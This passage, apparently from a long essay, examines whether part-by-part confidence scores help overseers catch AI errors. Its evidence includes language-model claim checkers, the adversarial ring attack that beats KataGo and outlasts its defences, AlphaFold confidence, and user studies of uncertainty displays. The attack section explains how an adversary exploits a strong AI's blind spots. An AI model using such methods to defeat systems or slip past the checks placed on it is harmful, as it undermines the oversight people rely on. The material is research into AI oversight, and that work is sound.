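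A single run of the checker found 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the physician confirmed, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. The repeated checks look almost independent, since three independent runs with a 38% chance each of finding an error would together find 76%. But the 59 errors exclude any that the checker missed every time, which repetition does not help find.

Most of the confirmed errors were near misses, such as a shifted numerical threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. The errors the physician found among accepted claims were similar. For instance, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues did not compare the checkers with GPT-5.4's own confidence, so the study doesn't show whether self-report would have exposed these errors as well.

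An outside check also depends on what the checker treats as evidence. In *AgenticFinBench*, between 43% and 91% of the claims that an agent's records didn't support turned out to be true, so missing support was a weak sign of error. A record can also support a false claim. One agent reported that inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970. Its retrieved reading notes gave the same figure, but the book they summarized gave about 2.5%. A checker that looked only at the agent's records would have accepted the 3% figure.

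### Which errors the numbers expose

Chauhan sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens a high probability. Different methods can detect the errors in each of the resulting groups.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | "Drift": comparing samples or an outside judge | "Entrenched": only an outside judge |
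| Low token probability | "Confabulation": any of the methods | "Knotted": token probabilities or an outside judge |

Claim confidence works best on confabulation. A model trained on little text about a minor painter may give a different birth year each time it is asked, with a low probability for each. When Chauhan tested three models on questions about obscure subjects, confabulation was the most common category of answer. Each answer was short and made one claim, and Chauhan has not yet tested the scheme on long answers.

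Entrenched errors are the most dangerous, because the model's consistency and its token probabilities both make the claim look safe. An outside judge can catch them only if it does not share the misconception. Chauhan used 500 unanswerable questions to test a case where a judge would probably share it. Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident invented answers to about 90% of the questions, and 62% of Llama's answers counted as entrenched. The figures for the other two models were higher but mean little, because the consistency measure gave every answer the same score.

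Nearly every method failed on these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The model's own estimate of whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.33, so it tended to rate invented answers above appropriate ones. Judges from other developers did little better than chance. A probe on Llama's final layer also failed, but one on an earlier layer reached 0.63, which suggests that the model's internal activity contained a weak sign of invented answers that its outputs did not show.

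Questions with a false premise cause a similar problem. If someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model that accepts the premise may give a year with high confidence. On a test built around misconceptions and false premises, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* reports a calibration error of 0.412 for GPT-4o's stated confidence in its claims. Having a second model cross-examine the answers reduced the error to 0.112, but AUROC was still only 0.41, so the better-calibrated scores did not help identify wrong answers.

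Some misleading answers contain no false claim. *The Warrant Gap* treats these half-truths as a separate problem that its method doesn't solve. If the answer about the drug had mentioned only the early trials, "In early trials the drug halved deaths" would deserve high confidence and pass any check against the evidence. The reader would still conclude that the drug works.

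## When the parts share the error of the whole

When a model gives the faulty part of its judgment low confidence, an overseer can see where to look for the error. When it is confident about that part, an overseer can still find the error if they know enough to see that the prediction is wrong. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 95% chance of winning, but Black's lead depends on a corner group that is dead. If the ownership map gives the group's points a 50% chance of being Black's, even a beginner knows where to look. If the map gives them a 98% chance, it provides no such warning, but a player who reads out the corner and finds that the group can't escape will see that both the 98% and the 95% are too high.

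In the 98% case, the error appears in both the verdict and the map, so neither looking for low confidence nor comparing the two outputs will find it. An overseer can still find it if she judges that part of the board better than the program does. This can happen even with a program that outplays every human. One attack on KataGo produced positions that beginners judge better than it does.

### An attack with rings

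In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program was trained much as KataGo had been, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

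The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass of the search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move.

The attacker is otherwise weak. It reached about novice level on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins against KataGo by capturing one large group. It leaves a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them with a chain of stones that links back to itself in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

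*Game analysis*, a page on the team's website, goes through one such game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. The attacker began setting up the small inner group at move 20 and encircling KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, thought that someone with only a few months' experience might have found such a move. KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

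Pelrine also learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the server. He won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost any opponent.

### A warning that came too late

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, which was too late to help. In 25 lost games at each of two search settings, Pelrine found the last move at which KataGo could still have won. On average, that move came 6.4 moves before the capture at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before the capture at ten million visits.

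In some games the estimate swung back and forth first. *Game analysis* gives the figures for one of them, in which the attacker captured the ring at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

If each estimate were the true probability at that moment, a fall from 99% to 1% could happen at most about once in a hundred times, and so could a rise from 1% to 99%. The last four swings in the table would then have a combined probability of about one in a hundred million. An overseer who followed the estimate over time could therefore have known by move 254 that something was badly wrong with it, without any breakdown into parts. But she could not have learned from the swings which group to look at.

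### What is known about the parts

No ownership maps appear to have been published for the ring positions, so the ring games show that KataGo's win estimates were wrong but not that its map was wrong too. Although the win estimates were very high, the map might have shown the ring as doubtful long before they changed. The map and the win probability can favour different players, as they sometimes did in the Taiwanese experiments. This would be easy to check, because the game records are public and KataGo can display a map for any position.

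The closest published evidence concerns KataGo's predicted score in an earlier attack. Wang and colleagues first trained a program that tricked KataGo into passing too soon when KataGo played without search. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the Tromp–Taylor rules every stone still on the board counts as alive. The attacker scattered easily captured stones through KataGo's territory. If the game ended before KataGo captured them, it got no points for the empty areas around them.

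KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, it always gave itself more than a 99.5% chance of winning and expected to win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.3 points. The win probability and the predicted score were both wrong in the same direction, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, it won all 1,600 games against this attacker. An ownership map that marked the scattered stones as dead would have correctly reflected the strength of the position but misled readers about how the game was about to end. A person who knew the scoring rule could have spotted the problem by looking at those stones.

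The attacker's own network evaluated the same positions accurately, predicting that it would win 98.6% of the time when it actually won 98.8%. The positions were therefore not too hard for a neural network to evaluate, but KataGo's games against itself had included almost nothing like them.

### Why a ring misleads the network

To see what was special about the rings, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone one space. They chose changes that didn't affect the best moves or which groups were alive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. An overseer could use the same kind of test without understanding the network. If a change that shouldn't matter greatly alters the network's evaluation, at least one of the two evaluations is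 wrong.

The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. At layer 26 of about 40, a few of the 256 grids of numbers differed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same grids stood out when they compared the original network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe and disappeared when the ring was already broken in both boards.

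These grids clearly respond to rings, but Wang and colleagues did not alter them to test whether this changed KataGo's judgement. They also point out that the error may start earlier in the network, because the original and retrained networks diverge sharply from around layer 21.

David Wu's explanation begins with how such a network could count liberties, the empty points that keep a group from being captured. KataGo's convolutional layers work mostly on neighbouring points, so the network has to pass a count along a group step by step. At each stone, it could add that stone's liberties to the count arriving from the east and pass the total west, with similar counts running in other directions. This gives the right answer for a chain with two ends.

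In a ring, the count never reaches an end. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four liberties. Each trip around the ring adds four to the count. A network with 40 blocks has enough steps for at least two trips, so it would count eight or more liberties when the opponent needs only four moves to capture the group. Avoiding the mistake would require a more complicated method that tracks which liberties have already been counted. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to push the network toward such a method.

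Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, if not in every detail. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu (posting as lightvector) wrote that the Go programs all generalize wrongly about life and death in the same way. RobertJasiek asked how Wu could tell that a program had any concept of living groups at all, since nobody had reverse-engineered the networks. The paired boards answer part of this objection, because they isolate the ring as the cause of the bad evaluations, but they don't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes.

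### Defences that did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include ring positions, which Wu had picked by hand. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from them. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the defended program.

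| Defence | Wins for the new attacker | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, to May 2024 | 75% | 4,096 |
| | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 4,096 |
| | 42% | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

Every attacker in the table used rings. KataGo's developers added positions from two attackers to the training data in February 2024, and one attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Another attacker then succeeded with a larger, oblong ring. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each defended network beat all the earlier attackers but usually lost to the next one, whose rings differed in size, position or the stones inside them. To a human player these differences are minor. The defence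 also weakened the network, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defended version.

The vision transformer tests part of Wu's explanation because it can combine information from distant points directly, without having to pass it from neighbour to neighbour. It was still vulnerable, which suggests that the convolutional design isn't the whole cause, though the transformer may have learned a similar shortcut in another way. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause for both designs. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

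One effective attack didn't involve rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier boards prevented it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but much less often at higher visit counts. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so the network evidently had not learned that the rule mattered there. Both its choice of move and its estimate of its chance of winning were wrong.

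The mistakes remained easy for people to see. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could defend against the attacks practically every time. Against a ring attack, she would capture the small group inside before the attacker captured the ring. If an ownership map showed the ring as safe, an amateur who looked at the ring would therefore see the error, but nothing on the map would mark the ring as a place to check.

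She could choose what to check by how much an error would matter instead of by how confident the map is. Suppose KataGo leads by 60 points, and the map marks a ring worth 40 points and three groups worth 10 points each as safe. Losing the ring would change the score by 80 points and lose the game, while losing one of the small groups would change the score by only 20. Checking the ring first makes sense even if the map gives all four groups a 99% chance of survival.

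### Checking one program against another

A second program seems like a natural way to find errors that the first can't flag. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, from October 2026, compared KataGo's ownership maps with maps averaged from 200 Leela Zero games per position. The comparison covered 50 positions from games that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against professionals. It counted only empty points, because including the points under stones would have inflated the agreement.

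The correlation between the two maps was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average difference at a point was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, or about 8 to 18 percentage points of probability. Noise from playing only 200 games adds no more than about 0.06 to the average difference, so some of the difference between the programs was real. Even where the maps differed most, they showed broadly the same groups as alive and the main borders in broadly the same places.

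This is good evidence that KataGo's map isn't just an artefact of its ownership head, but much weaker evidence that the map is right about unusual groups. If large endangered rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, the 70 games the positions came from probably didn't contain any. The comparison also left out occupied points, and a ring is mostly stones, so it would have missed most of a disagreement about one.

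Even on ring positions, the two programs might have agreed, because Leela Zero has the same weakness. The attacker that trained only against KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, and 5 of 142 against another program, ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a novice-level player should never beat either program. Pelrine also used the ring method to beat Leela Zero running at up to 100,000 visits per move. *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable too.

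Agreement between programs is stronger evidence that they are right when they rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose two programs each classify 10,000 groups as alive or dead, and each misclassifies 100.

| Errors in common | Groups on which they agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected if errors are independent) | 9,802 | 0.01% |
| 60 | 9,920 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

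If the programs' errors are independent, a mistake is about a hundred times less likely when they agree. If they have 60 errors in common, agreement reduces the error rate only from 1% to 0.6%. Both figures hold only if the groups are a fair sample. An opponent who knows the weakness can choose positions from the 60, and then the programs may agree and be wrong nearly every time. Disagreement is still useful, because it proves that at least one of the programs is mistaken.

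A better check uses a method that is unlikely to fail in the same way. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a solver that finds exact answers to certain endgame puzzles. The solver identifies the stones that are certainly safe, splits the rest of the board into independent areas and works out the value of each. On 22 published puzzles in which White can win by half a point, a strong KataGo network with 100 visits found a winning move 73.6% of the time. KataGo also played against the solver from a separate set of easier positions, all of which KataGo could win with correct play. With 500 visits, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

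More search didn't always help. In one puzzle, KataGo put White's chance of winning below 40% for every move, even after more than 200,000 visits, although one of the moves wins. In another, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. Comparing KataGo with a similar network couldn't establish such errors with certainty. But the solver works only on small boards and on positions that safe stones already divide into separate areas, so it can't evaluate the fight around a ring. Husna and Müller also compared moves and results, not ownership maps, though a solver that values each area separately would be well suited to checking a map.

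### Confidence in each part of a protein

In biology, experiments can provide the independent check. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A small head gives each residue, meaning each amino acid in the chain, a confidence from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. Its training target measures how well the prediction reproduces the distances between that residue and others nearby, with tolerances from 0.5 to 4 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are often about 1.5 ångströms apart.)

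The scores are informative on average. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind compared them with the known structures of 10,795 protein chains. Confidence and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 across chains, and the best-fit line was close to the line where the two are equal. Low scores therefore flag many of the parts that a biologist shouldn't trust.

AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence is high. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with data from X-ray crystallography. The median error for residues with a confidence above 90 was about 0.6 ångströms, but about 10% of these residues were off by more than 2 ångströms, compared with about 77% of residues with a confidence below 70. A biologist who checked only the low-confidence residues would miss the errors in the high-confidence ones, and an error of 2 ångströms in the wrong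 place can spoil the design of a drug.

Some of these discrepancies arise because a protein can change shape when it binds another molecule or is packed into a crystal, and AlphaFold 2 doesn't take such surroundings into account. The confidence score is also local, so if AlphaFold predicts two halves of a protein correctly but puts them at the wrong angle to each other, nearly every residue can deserve a high score while the overall shape is wrong. The Go map has a similar limitation, but AlphaFold has a separate output for this problem. This output, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far off the relative positions of pairs of residues may be.

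In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether newer models respond sensibly to physically implausible inputs, using AlphaFold 3 and three similar models that predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. One test used a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They replaced the residues around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The models still put ATP in the same site. When the researchers filled the site with bulky phenylalanine instead, the predictions were still biased towards the original position, and some had overlapping atoms.

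The models seem to have partly reproduced a familiar arrangement without computing whether it was still possible. Because all four tended to do so, their agreement would have been poor evidence that ATP binds there, just as agreement between Go programs is poor evidence that a ring is safe. Simple software can detect the overlapping atoms, which reveal the error whatever the model's reported confidence. The error is harder to catch in the glycine version, because the predicted structure can look normal to anyone who doesn't notice that the contacts are gone.

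## Whether overseers who see the parts catch more errors

An amateur can see that a ring of stones in one of KataGo's lost games is in danger, but only if she looks at it. Whether a breakdown leads people to look in the right places depends on the people as well as the model. They may ignore a score that ranks errors well, and a score that ranks errors poorly may distract them from the real mistakes. To find out whether a breakdown helps, researchers have to show it to people and count the errors they catch.

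### What a fair test measures

A fair test uses the same cases for people who see the breakdown and people who don't. The experimenter has to know where the errors are, either because she planted them or because experts have checked the cases. She counts the errors people find and their false alarms (the correct parts they reject), since someone who rejects everything finds every error. She also records how long they take, because people may find more errors by working longer.

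Studies need to measure how often people accept wrong outputs, not just how accurate people are overall. If a model is right in 90% of cases, people who accept every answer are 90% accurate but catch no errors. A display that makes people trust the model more could therefore raise their accuracy while reducing the number of errors they catch.

Ratings of how much people like or trust a display can't replace counts of the errors they catch. Do and Weisz (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, asked 104 people to compare ways of presenting a language model's answers. Participants liked answers with colour-coded phrases best, found them easy to check and trusted them more. But trust should rise when an answer is right and fall when it is wrong, so people who trust answers more in general may also miss more errors.

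People also misjudge how much a display helps them. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a negated statement. Translators who saw suspect words highlighted corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who saw plain text. Yet most of them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

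In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023), 90 people compared cars using either an ordinary search engine or a language model. On a question the model tended to get wrong, 93% of the search engine users chose the right car, compared with 47% of the language model users. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

### The arithmetic of flags

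Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to check 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Without help, she spends 36 seconds on each claim and finds 20 of the false ones. A model flags the 100 claims for which its confidence is lowest, and these include 35 of the false ones. If she checks only the flagged claims, she has six minutes for each and can find up to 35 false claims.

But if the model is confident in most of its errors, the flagged claims may include only 10 of the false ones. If she again checks only the flagged claims, she finds at most 10 errors, half as many as she found without help. So a score can make a reviewer worse at finding errors even if it picks them out better than chance. Here, 100 random claims would include only five false ones on average.

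She could instead spend half her time on the flagged claims and half on the rest. The last row of the table covers this case, assuming she finds 80% of the errors among the flagged claims and 25% of the errors among the rest.

| What the reviewer does | Errors found if the flags cover 35 | Errors found if the flags cover 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 1,000 claims and ignores the flags | 20 | 20 |
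| Checks only the flagged claims | up to 35 | up to 10 |
| Divides her time equally | about 32 | 18 |

Dividing her time protects her if the flags are bad, and she loses little by it if they are good. She can't tell from the flags which case she is in. She could try to find out by carefully checking 100 random unflagged claims, which would contain about two errors on average if the flags are good and four if they are bad. But that would take another ten hours, and the difference is small enough that chance could easily mislead her.

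### Rewards broken into components

In one of the earliest controlled studies, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training saw 14 decisions by an agent playing a simple strategy game. For each object it could attack, the agent predicted six kinds of future reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one, and then attacked the object with the highest total. One group saw the six predictions as bars, another saw heat maps of what the predictions depended on, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

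Participants tried to predict each of the agent's decisions and later described how it made them. People who saw the bars gave better descriptions on average than people who didn't (p = 0.012), although only the group with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither. No display made people consistently better at predicting the agent's decisions.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It appeared never to attack a friendly object when it had another option, but it often predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. The researchers traced this to training, when the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random. Eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the bars. This is good evidence that a breakdown can reveal an error that the agent's choices don't show. But roughly 60 people saw the bars, so most missed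 it. More might have found the flaw if the researchers had asked them to look for faults rather than describe the agent.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a similar benefit in a Pac-Man game and a highway driving task. The bars helped people judge which rewards an agent preferred, and adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not help further. This study also measured how well people understand an agent, which should help them find its errors but is not the same as finding them.

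### Highlighting doubtful figures and words

The clearest gain in finding errors comes from a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. They gave 120 people a search tool based on GPT-3, an early language model, and asked them to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw plain answers. For a second group, the tool showed a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the other figures in green. In the third comparison, where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw both colours.

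The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who began the third comparison by asking the whole question at once, 15 of 31 with colours made a meaningful second query, compared with 2 of 19 without. The colours led to little unnecessary checking. In the second comparison, where the answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 people with colours asked again, compared with 2 of 19 without.

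However, the researchers arranged for the errors to be low-confidence. They gave the model the correct figures for every query except the first one in the third comparison. The experiment therefore resembles the case where the flags cover most of the errors. It doesn't show how people would have reacted to a confident error, which would have appeared in green.

Low probability is a poor guide to errors in some kinds of text. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct three pieces of model-written code, with ten minutes for each. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability, and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

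| Highlights | Average time | Tests the code passed | Highlighted tokens that people changed | Same tokens changed without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | | |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% | 47% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit. A model has many reasonable names to choose from when it introduces a variable, so the name it picks has a low probability even if nothing is wrong with it. Highlighting the code people were likely to edit made them faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did, and they focused their changes on the highlighted code. The study was small, and the differences in tests passed, though they look large, were not statistically significant.

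The edit predictions also had an advantage that a real tool would lack, because they came from six other programmers who had already corrected the same code. Even so, the highlights based on them may have encouraged some people to stop too early. In one task, removing one highlighted character made the code pass every available test but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted that solution. A similar proportion did so in the other conditions, but these three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with the low-probability highlights.

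In the translation study, by contrast, highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors. No other kind of highlight marked all of them. This may be partly because people had planted the errors. The model would probably not have produced a sentence with its meaning reversed, so its uncertainty about such a sentence is likely to be high. Its uncertainty may be a much weaker guide to its own mistakes, because it produced those words itself.

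### Too much detail, or false reassurance

The main objection to dense displays is that they can overload people or give them false reassurance. The strategy game provides some evidence of overload. The group that saw both bars and heat maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In three of the 14 decisions, that group was the worst at predicting the agent, while the group with no explanation was the best.

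Long written reasoning causes similar trouble. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models for *When the Chain Breaks*, and many found the reasoning too long and repetitive to follow. The researchers built a system that flags doubtful steps and draws the links between them. In two case studies and interviews with 16 people, they found that it helped users locate errors. But the system also flags factual steps when it finds no evidence about them, so users must sort out some false alarms.

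False reassurance is a more serious problem because people may not notice it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answer with an explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which the readers did not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognizing errors.

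When the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An overseer who could pass doubtful answers to a specialist might still benefit.

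Those experiments used one expression of confidence for a whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared coarse and fine displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a fixed answer from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a heat map of uncertain words. They could follow links and search the web before deciding.

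| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| For each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are not significant. The heat map significantly increased overall agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same shift would have raised accuracy, although people would still have accepted more of its errors.

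With step scores, by contrast, participants followed links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when they saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere. But people may mainly have skipped searches they didn't need, since they searched the web to check 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones. Even so, this did not help them reject more of the wrong answers.

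The study can't isolate the effect of detail. The word scores were token probabilities and the step scores were confidences that the model stated, so the displays differed in where the scores came from as well as in how detailed they were. The researchers also didn't correct the scores for overconfidence, because they wanted to reproduce what people would see in practice. Better scores might have improved the results.

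Even accurate scores cannot flag a missing step. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined the reasoning of six models that interpret images and text, and reported that omissions were the most common errors in their explanations and also the ones people detected least. With a half-truth like the one about the drug trials, a display could correctly give every claim high confidence and still make the reader less likely to ask what is missing.

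### Choosing what to show

Defenders of these displays can reply that the harm comes from showing the wrong things. The best evidence for this is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, and gave its reasoning and a verdict on each claim. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone.

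People did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers tested different displays on these sentences, with about 70 people in each condition. Showing the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 84% when the checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when the checker was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79% when the checker was right and did not significantly change it when the checker was wrong. With this display, overall accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%.

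*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People checked a model's answers against a document using either relevant passages or model-written explanations. Both saved time compared with reading the document unaided, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and become worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages were a better compromise for simple questions, though reading the whole document may have been more accurate for complex ones.

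Readers shown a quotation as evidence can compare it with the claim, instead of only deciding whether to believe a score such as "90%". This suggests using scores to choose which claims to present and evidence to help people judge them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which groups doubtful passages, ranks them by priority, explains each concern and suggests what the reader could do about it. In a study of 18 people with a limited budget for checking, participants worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload than with plain confidence cues. The study was small, and because the system changes several things at once, the results don't show which changes helped.

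A display that helps at first may also stop helping as people improve. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again after the raters had gained practice, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display made people significantly worse. An organization that tested a display on new staff might therefore keep using it long after it had started to make them less accurate.

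Better displays also can't help people catch errors in sentences they never see. The researchers tried accepting the AI checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sending only the other 280 sentences to people. With the evidence display and a majority vote among several people, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided people in the first round. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since unaided people reached 90.3% in the later round.

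The reported accuracies imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences that people reviewed. The other 125, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. This was true even though the checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated and distinguished its mistakes from its correct judgments well enough to be useful.

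### Experts, model overseers and stronger systems

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in what they were checking. The programmers and translators were, but they were correcting early models whose mistakes a professional could usually recognize. Their results don't show whether a specialist would benefit from a breakdown of an answer when she could not have produced the answer herself. She might use the breakdown better than a layperson because she can test individual claims, but she might also trust it too much, particularly if the system had been right in most of their earlier disagreements.

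The DeepMind study comes closest to this situation, since its AI checker was more accurate overall than the people who used it. But the researchers tested the displays on sentences where people were already better than the checker. They also recruited people for general competence rather than skill in checking facts. It is harder to find a stronger system's confident errors in a field where the overseer is usually the weaker judge.

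Other models could do some of this checking. A model can read all 361 values on an ownership map or hundreds of step scores without getting tired, as a person would, but it may share the errors it is supposed to find. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) asks a model to correct wrong answers, either with feedback only on the answer or with added information about which steps had low confidence. This tests whether step scores help a model repair an answer. Because every answer starts out wrong, it can't show whether the scores help a model notice an error or lead it to spoil correct answers. The cardiology system shows that the second risk is real, since it introduced new errors when it rewrote claims that its checker had flagged.

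It is hard to test whether people can catch a stronger system's errors, because the experimenter must know of errors that the system missed. In Go, the public ring games provide such errors. Researchers could mix positions from these games with ordinary positions in which every large group is safe, and ask players of different strengths to find any group that KataGo misjudges. Half of the players would see only the win probability, and the other half would also see the ownership map. If the map marks the rings as safe, players who see it might find fewer of the misjudged groups than those who have to read the whole board themselves.

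## Whether the prediction reflects what drives the decision

Suppose KataGo recommends a move on the left side of the board, and its ownership map shows every black group as safe. A player can treat the groups' safety as the reason for the recommendation only if the information used to produce the map also affected the choice of move.

### Four relations between a prediction and a decision

An auxiliary prediction can be related to a decision in four ways, and each needs its own test.

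| Relation | Test |
|---|---|
| Both track the same facts | Compare the prediction with the decision in many cases |
| Both use the same internal features | Trace the connections inside the network |
| Training on one shaped the other | Train the system again without the prediction's target and compare its decisions |
| The decision depends on the prediction, or on the features behind it, when the system runs | Change the prediction or those features and see whether the decision changes |

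A prediction is faithful in the causal sense only if the system uses the prediction itself to decide, as in the last row. In that case, deleting the prediction changes what the system does. If the decision depends only on the features used to make the prediction, the system would decide the same way without it, but a reader who sees the prediction still learns about something that influenced the decision.

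The other relations are weaker. Two weather services that never consult each other usually agree, because they forecast the same weather. Similarly, Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues found that the ownership map and the win probability usually favoured the same player. One would expect this of any two fairly accurate outputs, whether or not one affected the other.

### Predictions that match an agent's actions

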